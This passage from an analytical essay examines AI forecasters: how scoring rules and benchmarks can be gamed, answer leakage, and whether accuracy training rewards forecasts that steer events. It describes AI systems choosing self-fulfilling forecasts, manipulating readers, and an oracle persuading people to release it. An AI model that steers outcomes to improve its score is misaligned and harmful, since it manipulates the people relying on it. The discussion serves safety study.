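These experiments are a weak test of collusion and of unequal skill, because the rivals were versions of one network. The two scores always add up to zero, so colluding forecasters can't gain as a pair by lying, but they don't lose anything either. If an insurer who wants to save money on intensive care pays both to give the forecasts in the last row, their scores will be the same as those of two honest forecasters. The insurer does have to pay each forecaster more than the 0.56 they could gain by breaking the deal.

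Unequal skill is a more serious weakness. Suppose 20% of patients die with treatment X and 25% with treatment Y. B is right about X but thinks that 60% die with Y. A knows both figures but says 19% for Y, so the hospital chooses Y and five more patients in every hundred die. A's forecast is off by 6 points and B's by 35, so A beats B by about 0.12 in squared error. B has no reason to object, since it expects A to lose badly. A gains by lying because its false forecast is still closer to the truth than B's. If B is right about the better treatment, A can't gain by steering the hospital to a treatment whose death rate is higher by more than B's error on that treatment.

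Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have the same problem. In these markets, a client chooses an action by comparing the prices of conditional contracts, like those on a party's possible nominees. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier traders put the chance of a profit at 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really 33% and agrees about wind. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't changed the wind forecast. If the trader claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader's 33% beats the earlier 67% by 0.11 on the Brier scale.

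### Choosing between correct forecasts

None of these accuracy scores gives the newspaper a good reason to say 10% instead of 90% when either forecast would be correct. The Brier score rates both equally. Scoring only the error gives each a zero, and so does scoring against a rival who knows how readers will react.

The exponential score rewards the newspaper more for the forecast that leads to a run. Replacing k with −k reverses this, so the newspaper's best forecast is about 8%, after which a run has about a 9% chance. But whoever picks the sign of k has to know beforehand whether a low probability is good, as it is for a run, or bad, as it is for a bank finding a buyer.

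A client who wants the bank to survive can add a reward for survival to the accuracy score. If the newspaper is scored on its error plus a penalty of 0.01 for each run, it will prefer the low forecast to the high one. But the penalty also gives the newspaper a reason to understate the chance of a run slightly, because a lower forecast makes a run less likely. It would publish about 9.4% when the real chance would be about 9.8%.

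## What do today's scores of AI forecasters measure?

Tests of AI forecasters often score them relative to other forecasts, mainly to adjust for some questions being harder than others. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. ForecastBench, a leading test of AI systems, subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. These tests can measure how well an AI system predicts events, but not what happens when people act on its forecasts, because almost nobody acts on forecasts made for a test.

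### The tests and their results

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, sets 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The institute converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

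The human comparison group is 39 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

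Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, because the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

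Index scores from different months aren't comparable either. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the nearest AI system at 75.8, while the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6 with the same forecasts, because the pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's index.

Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison, because its bots and humans answer the same questions at the same time. In its tournament in early 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then compared the median forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

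100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it).

The bots' average score of −1.25 means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20, or about 18% less. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Other tests compare AI systems with markets. Prophet Arena, from the University of Chicago, gives every model the same background material on live market questions. FutureX lets each AI agent do its own research, so the scores mix skill at searching with skill at reasoning. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) separated these skills in *ForecastGym*. Every two days in September 2026, they saved what four search services returned for 150 open market questions, then gave each model the same saved results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang,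 Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, which asked eight models 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six leading models traded with real money.

| Test | Compared with | Result for the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions, August 2026 | Superforecasters, 75.6 on the index | Best system 76.6 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Ten professionals, 99 questions | −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) |
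| FABench, as of 1 July 2026 | Polymarket prices, 54 questions | Six of eight models between 1.8 index points below and 2.7 above |
| ForecastGym, September 2026 | Market prices, Brier score 0.176 | Brier scores from 0.208 to 0.244 |
| Prediction Arena, early 2026 | Other traders on Kalshi | Losses of 16.0% to 30.8% |

By mid-2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert humans. How they compare with markets depends on the questions. Tao and colleagues' models came within 0.004 of the market on ordinary sports bets and fell behind mostly on subjects such as album sales and awards. For one album, which had 61,000 first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, while traders saw a 99% chance of more than 50,000.

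Switching the search service also changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four main models. But most of that change came from one weak service, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear difference among eleven bots that used the same model with different search tools.

### Why the scores contain little influence

Most of these forecasts reach only the people running the test, so nobody else can react to them before the outcome. The response function is therefore nearly flat, and McCarthy's assumption nearly holds. The assumption holds exactly in a back-test, which asks about past events as if their outcomes were still unknown, because a forecast can't change an event that has already happened.

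Forecasts can't affect some of the live events either. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an earthquake's aftershocks, and point out that a hurricane forecast can save many lives without altering the storm's path. But a forecast could change the answer to a question about how many people the hurricane will kill, because people who read it may leave.

Market prices can still influence outcomes in ways that affect a model's score. If a low price persuades donors to abandon a candidate, who then loses, a model that copied the price will score well even if nobody read its forecast. The public can also look up Prophet Arena's probabilities, including for a recession, according to the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, but a few people looking them up won't cause a recession.

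### Leaked answers

Back-tests have a different problem, because the answers already exist and can leak into search results. To measure this leakage, Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, asking the search services only for pages published before the original date. One service's results all but revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Websites often update old pages, so a preview of a match may become a report of the result without its date changing. With these search results, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080, far better than the market, but it scored 0.224 with results the researchers had saved before the outcomes.

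Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by combining live searches with an archive of about 20 million news pages that a web crawler had saved before 1 July. An AI reviewer that didn't see the questions checked each live page and withheld 16% of them. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that models got from searching, so leaks through the live pages can't explain most of it.

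The choice of questions can also reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2025, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have a known answer in 2025 only if she had already died.

A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Researchers usually check for this by comparing its scores on events before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a similar check using only events that five models couldn't have seen in training. The check wrongly flagged four of the five, because they did better on the earlier events, where their knowledge was less out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leaks from this effect, so researchers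 need something else, such as a similar model whose training ended earlier.

Even a partial leak can greatly improve a score. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the actual outcome. The gap shrinks to 1 − w of its original size, and the Brier score falls by a fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

An honest forecast of 30% for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.49. If leaked information about the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%, the error falls to 0.12. This reduction is three-quarters of what the forecaster would get by moving all the way to 100%.

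### Copied prices and correlated questions

On market questions, ForecastBench's organisers show forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting this price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the index in August 2026. Of the 527 entries he tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after he corrected for multiple tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

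The institute had also run its own models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, but would have scored higher by copying the price exactly. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from 25 ForecastBench rounds. It also finds that superforecasters added far more information than the models in the one round that had superforecaster data.

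It's fair for a model to use the market price, which the superforecasters also saw. But a high score on these questions doesn't show that the model would help someone who can look up the price, or that it could forecast an event that has no market. ForecastGym and FABench provide better evidence of independent skill because their designers withheld market prices from the models.

Correlated questions cause a different error, because they can reward gambling. Suppose a hundred questions depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. Each event has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% for every question and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who bets on the first party says 80% every time, and expects 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. The gambler expects a worse score on average, 0.34, but beats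 the honest forecaster half the time. If another gambler bets on the second party, one of the two will almost always rank first.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking. When a ranking has many entrants, some can also place high by luck. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complained that with enough evaluations an AI system would eventually beat the human score by chance.

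### When the public can see the forecast

AI forecasters are already cheap enough for many people to consult. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a company's AI system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance. A human team might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The post also predicts that people will trust a familiar AI brand more readily than experts they have never heard of.

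If so, one model may answer the same question for millions of people, and any mistake it makes would reach all of them. A thousand human advisers would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out. Consulting several models may not help much. Tao and colleagues found that models' forecasts became more alike as an event approached, without becoming more accurate.

The same post published two AI systems' odds, 1% and 2.2%, of a US-China treaty to slow AI development. The author's political allies were putting money and effort into the treaty, and he didn't give up hope. A less committed donor might have given up, which would have made the treaty a little less likely.

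AI agents also trade on the markets that researchers use as a benchmark. The post quotes a founder who said that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and had already taken most of the easy money. This is one person's account, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference. But if AI traders correct prices on that scale, comparing an AI system with the market becomes partly circular. Suppose AI systems give an event a 60% chance, other traders give it 40%, and the AI systems' trades raise the price to 50%. If the event happens, the AI systems' forecast scores 0.16 and the price scores 0.25. Without their trades, the price would have scored 0.36. By improving the price, their trades reduced their lead over the market from 0.20 to 0.09.

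There is some evidence that AI forecasts change what people believe. In an experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and four colleagues gave some an AI assistant to help them make forecasts and others a weaker model that gave no probabilities. The first group was 24% to 28% more accurate, depending on the version of the assistant. One version helped even though it had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The experiment measured people's accuracy, not whether their new beliefs changed what they did. The tests in the table measure only accuracy or profit, not how AI forecasts affect donations, votes, market prices or the events themselves.

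### One forecast at two levels of reach

A test score may not carry over to public use, because forecasts can have almost no effect on outcomes during the test and a large effect afterwards. Suppose a model gives a charity a 10% chance of raising the money it needs this year, when its real chance is 40%. Publishing the forecast moves the real chance towards 10%, closing a fraction of the gap equal to the share of donors who rely on the model. During the test no donors rely on it, so the chance stays at 40%. If a popular chatbot later starts using the model and 60% of donors rely on it, the chance falls to 22%.

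| | Charity's chance | Error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 40% | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.33 |
| In the chatbot | 22% | 0.014 | 0.172 | 0.19 |

The model's score has gone from worse than always saying 50% to clearly better, although the model has learned nothing and the charity has lost nearly half its chance of success. If the low forecast instead prompted donors to give more, raising the charity's chance to 58%, the same forecast would score 0.47. The test score doesn't show which reaction to expect.

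### What a record should state

A developer could make an AI forecaster's record easier to interpret by publishing the facts in the table below. The entries are for a hypothetical case in which the model made the same forecast for 1,000 similar charities and the developer withheld 100 of the forecasts at random.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Who saw each forecast, and when | The chatbot's users, from the day of the forecast |
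| Reach | 60% of donors relied on the model |
| Share withheld | 10%, chosen at random |
| Conditions attached | No large donor offers to match other gifts |
| Measured influence | 22% of charities succeeded after a published forecast, 40% after a withheld one |
| Brier score | 0.19 for published forecasts, 0.33 for withheld ones |
| Score for always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| Score for always giving the average success rate | 0.17 for published forecasts, 0.24 for withheld ones |

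Giving the average success rate every time would have beaten the model in both groups, but someone who saw only its scores of 0.19 and 0.25 would think it had some skill. Comparing forecasters with that baseline wouldn't expose every influential one, because the newspaper that tossed a coin over identical banks would have beaten the baseline. For market questions, the developer should also give the score for copying the market price.

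It is easy to prove when a forecast was made. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a live test that records AI forecasts on a public blockchain, so nobody can alter them later. A forecast's reach is harder to establish, because a company can count how many people asked a question but not how many acted on the answer. Measuring influence also requires a large enough sample. With 100 withheld forecasts, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so an 18-point effect is detectable but a 2-point effect isn't.

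## Would rewarding an AI for accuracy teach it to steer events?

An AI system can't learn to influence readers from a test in which nobody reads its forecasts. But developers also train forecasting systems on accuracy scores, and once the public reads a system's forecasts, its training data can include events that those forecasts moved. Researchers worried about this long before AI forecasters were any good, mostly in discussions of oracle AI, question-answering systems proposed as a safer alternative to AI that acts in the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that an oracle could manipulate its readers, and they deliberately assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it.

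The worry about forecasts is milder and doesn't require anything so clever. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even a purely predictive AI may in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, a system built only for accuracy ends up interfering with the world. The main character thinks of Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever and realises that it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

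### Three ways to get a better score

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects real cases that resemble the story. They involve at least three different problems.

A forecaster may be able to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, her chance becomes 10%. The same is true of 90% and, less stably, of 80%. Rewarding accuracy rules out 80% but, as with the newspaper's bank-run forecasts, gives the oracle no reason to choose 10% over 90% or the reverse. Herbert Simon noted in 1954 that an election forecast could likewise prove correct because its publication defeated the candidate who would otherwise have won.

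Heitzig argues that the influence itself is harmless, since people consult oracles so they can act on the answers, and that the danger lies in letting the oracle choose which answer to give. He would have it report a range set by a fixed rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. Suppose the founder's chance is 50% if she gets no answer, and that repeatedly correcting a forecast of 50% leads down to 10%. One version of the rule would then report "10% to 50%". Another, which has to include every self-fulfilling value, would report "10% to 90%". The second range is almost useless to the founder, and Heitzig acknowledges that proper scoring rules don't work well for ranges.

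A forecaster can also make events more predictable, even if there is only one correct forecast. A system that predicts clicks could raise its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. The collection's historical parallel is the permanent surname, which states imposed partly to make people easier to identify, tax and conscript. But those states wanted revenue and soldiers, and had no accuracy score to improve.

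Finally, a forecaster may change an outcome by means other than its forecast, like the traders who bet on an event and then change it. In 2017 Delphi Analytica, an unknown outfit, published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, by 30% to 26%. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running. The pollster may have mainly wanted to fool journalists.

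A system that can trade or post online has more ways to steer events, such as publishing a fake poll, than one that can only output a probability. A system that outputs a probability with an explanation falls between the two. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing may choose words that make its answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, reduces this risk by picking answers from a short list that people have judged safe. If the answers are whole-number percentages, the list has only 101 entries. This limits persuasion, but the oracle can still choose between the founder's 10% and 90%.

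None of the collected cases shows a system learning to steer events because someone scored it for accuracy. Whether a system would learn this depends on how its developers train it.

### What each kind of training rewards

Training can reward an AI for steering events only if its forecast affects the world and the world then affects its reward. The counterfactual oracle removes the second effect, as the diagrams in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) show.

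Suppose a system forecasts whether startups will find funding. Without a published forecast, 60% of them do. If investors read a forecast of p, the chance becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

Suppose a startup's chance of finding funding is 0.3 + 0.6p, where p is the publicly forecast probability. The only correct public forecast is 75%, because 75% of startups given that forecast find funding. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, simplifies to 0.3 − 0.2p². An AI rewarded on that score would therefore do best by forecasting 100%, after which 90% of startups find funding.

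To keep things simple, let the system give every startup the same forecast. After each outcome y (1 for funding, 0 for none), its developers adjust p to reduce the squared error, using gradient descent:

p ← p + 0.1(y − p).

If the system trains on past startups, the outcome y averages 0.6 whatever it forecasts, so its forecast p settles at 60%. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* argues that a system trained this way may never learn to influence outcomes, because doing so gives no advantage on data it can't change. Training on sealed forecasts of future events works the same way. The system's public forecasts will still be wrong, because publishing 60% raises the chance to 66%.

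If they train on live startups and publish each forecast, the outcome y averages f(p). At a forecast of 60%, the chance is 66%, so the first step moves p to 60.6% on average. The steps continue until p reaches 75%, where the forecast matches the outcomes. A forecast of 100% would score better, but the steps stop at 75% because the rule compares forecasts only against the outcome that occurred and ignores that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. Programmers call treating the outcome as fixed in this way a stop-gradient.

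Full retraining on each new batch of outcomes reaches the fixed point faster, with forecasts that begin 60%, 66%, 69.6%, 71.8%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that gradient steps converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it, the steps are small, and the forecast has weak enough influence near that point. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one the system reaches, as it did for the newspaper that corrected its bank-run forecasts by trial and error. Retraining can therefore settle on a harmful self-fulfilling forecast, even though it doesn't reward the system for choosing a convenient one.

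Reinforcement learning updates the system differently. The system samples forecasts at random, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. Suppose it forecasts 75% half the time and 95% the other half, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. When the developers publish the forecasts, 75% averages a Brier score of 0.19 and 95% averages 0.12. A standard update with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of forecasting 95% from 50% to 50.4%, and later updates keep raising it. If the developers keep the forecasts sealed, 75% averages 0.26 and 95% averages 0.36, so the same update lowers the probability of forecasting 95%.

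| Training | Final forecast | Chance of funding once published | Expected Brier score in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events, or sealed forecasts | 60% | 66% | 0.23 |
| Gradient steps or retraining on published forecasts | 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| Reinforcement learning on published forecasts | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each possible forecast and picks the one with the highest estimate, has the same effect as the last row. A search over training settings also has this effect if it keeps whichever version scores best on live questions, even if each version learns by gradient steps.

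Some reinforcement learning on published forecasts rewards steering less strongly. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, which samples several forecasts for the same question and rewards each one relative to the others. If all the forecasts are scored against the same outcome, making the event easier to predict raises all their scores together, so most of the gain from steering cancels, much as it does in Hudson's joint scoring. The incentive would return if the developers showed each sampled forecast to a different group of readers and scored it on what that group did.

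Published training runs mostly avoid the problem by accident. According to Han and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 Polymarket events that had already ended, and Jeen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on roughly 10,000 past questions. Han's group trained three small language models on live questions, 500 a day for eight days. The system stored each forecast until the following evening, then looked up the outcome and updated the model. The models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. Investors and voters never saw the stored forecasts, so they were in effect sealed, and the experiment did not test for influence.

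### Experiments on learned steering

The most direct evidence comes from very small systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a learner predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. They also arranged that if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other would be exactly zero at the next step, and so perfectly predictable. A learner could therefore accept some error now to make its task easier later.

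Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used the loophole. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often used the loophole. Those that happened to predict above 0.5 got numbers that were easier to predict, so they scored better and were copied. The scoring rule did not change, and no learner had to work out why its task had become easier.

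In a second test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting added half a point to the current reward but took a full point off the next one. Training counted only the current reward, so the researchers expected the learner to defect, and without selection a simple learner did. But a Q-learner that moved at random 10% of the time cooperated on 80% to 90% of its moves in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperation followed cooperation and most of its defection followed defection, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

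A forecaster could make the same mistake. If its forecasts change little from week to week, its confident forecasts will tend to come when its earlier confident forecasts have made events easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if its goals don't extend beyond its next answer, and this test shows that rewarding a system only for its next answer may not ensure that.

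The third test simulated a news site that predicted which article each user would click. Showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less. Over 20 runs, selection among 20 learners made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so better predictors changed users' interests more.

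Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's steering went to the next learner in that copy. This mostly worked in the first two tests but failed on the news site.

Hudson's small networks also learned to steer a simulated client when training let them benefit from its choices. But all these systems are tiny, and the researchers built in the opportunity to steer. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether a large language model trained for accuracy learns to steer events through its forecasts. The argument that one would is theoretical, supported by toy examples.

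### How likely is it in practice?

Rewarding an AI for accuracy may not teach it to steer events, partly because a single forecast rarely changes the outcome much, so the reward for steering is hard to detect. Suppose the correct forecast is 70% and each point added to the forecast raises the real chance by only 0.02 points. A learner that tried 60% and 80% equally often would find that 80% scored better by 0.0016 on average. It would need about 33,000 published forecasts of each before that difference was as large as one standard error. At 500 questions a day, this would take more than four months.

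A popular system could collect that many in a day. Its influence would also grow with its audience, as in the example of the charity and the chatbot. Fybish and Susnjak note that influential firms can steer whole populations towards more profitable outcomes. Small effects matter more if a model answers millions of related questions and its errors are all in the same direction.

Selection can favour steering even when a model has no way to represent its own influence, as it did with Krueger's first learner, which had only two adjustable numbers. Without such a representation, though, a system can probably only repeat patterns that training happened to reward, and couldn't work out how to influence a new kind of event. The training data of large language models certainly covers bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, but it is unclear whether the models would apply that information to their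 own forecasts.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept that a capable predictor will model the effects of its own answers, and try to ensure that training never rewards those effects. Their rule forbids using the results of the model's published outputs for training or for choosing future models. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in training favours. This argument applies better to harm that takes thousands of answers than to harm from a single one, as when a newspaper's honest forecast starts a bank run. For such cases, the design relies on a separate check that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. The proposal is still theoretical,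 and it gives only a list of requirements for one of its main steps, separating facts from things people have merely said.

Developers can also avoid the problem by training only on past or sealed questions. This is the strongest objection because it removes the reward for steering, however many people use the finished system. It leaves public forecasts slightly wrong, like the 60% that becomes 66%. Correcting this by retraining on published outcomes with ordinary gradient steps moves the system towards a fixed point, without rewarding it for choosing a particular one.

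A company can easily undo this precaution when it decides which version to release. Suppose it has trained two versions on sealed questions, and one forecasts 75% for the startups while the other is overconfident and forecasts 95%. If it tries both on the public and keeps the one with the better record, it will keep the overconfident one, which scores 0.12 against 0.19 (lower is better). Customers who choose the service with the best published record make the same mistake. This can happen even if nobody intends any influence and each version learned from data it could not affect. If the company compared the two versions on sealed forecasts instead, the 75% version would win, with a score of 0.26 against 0.36.
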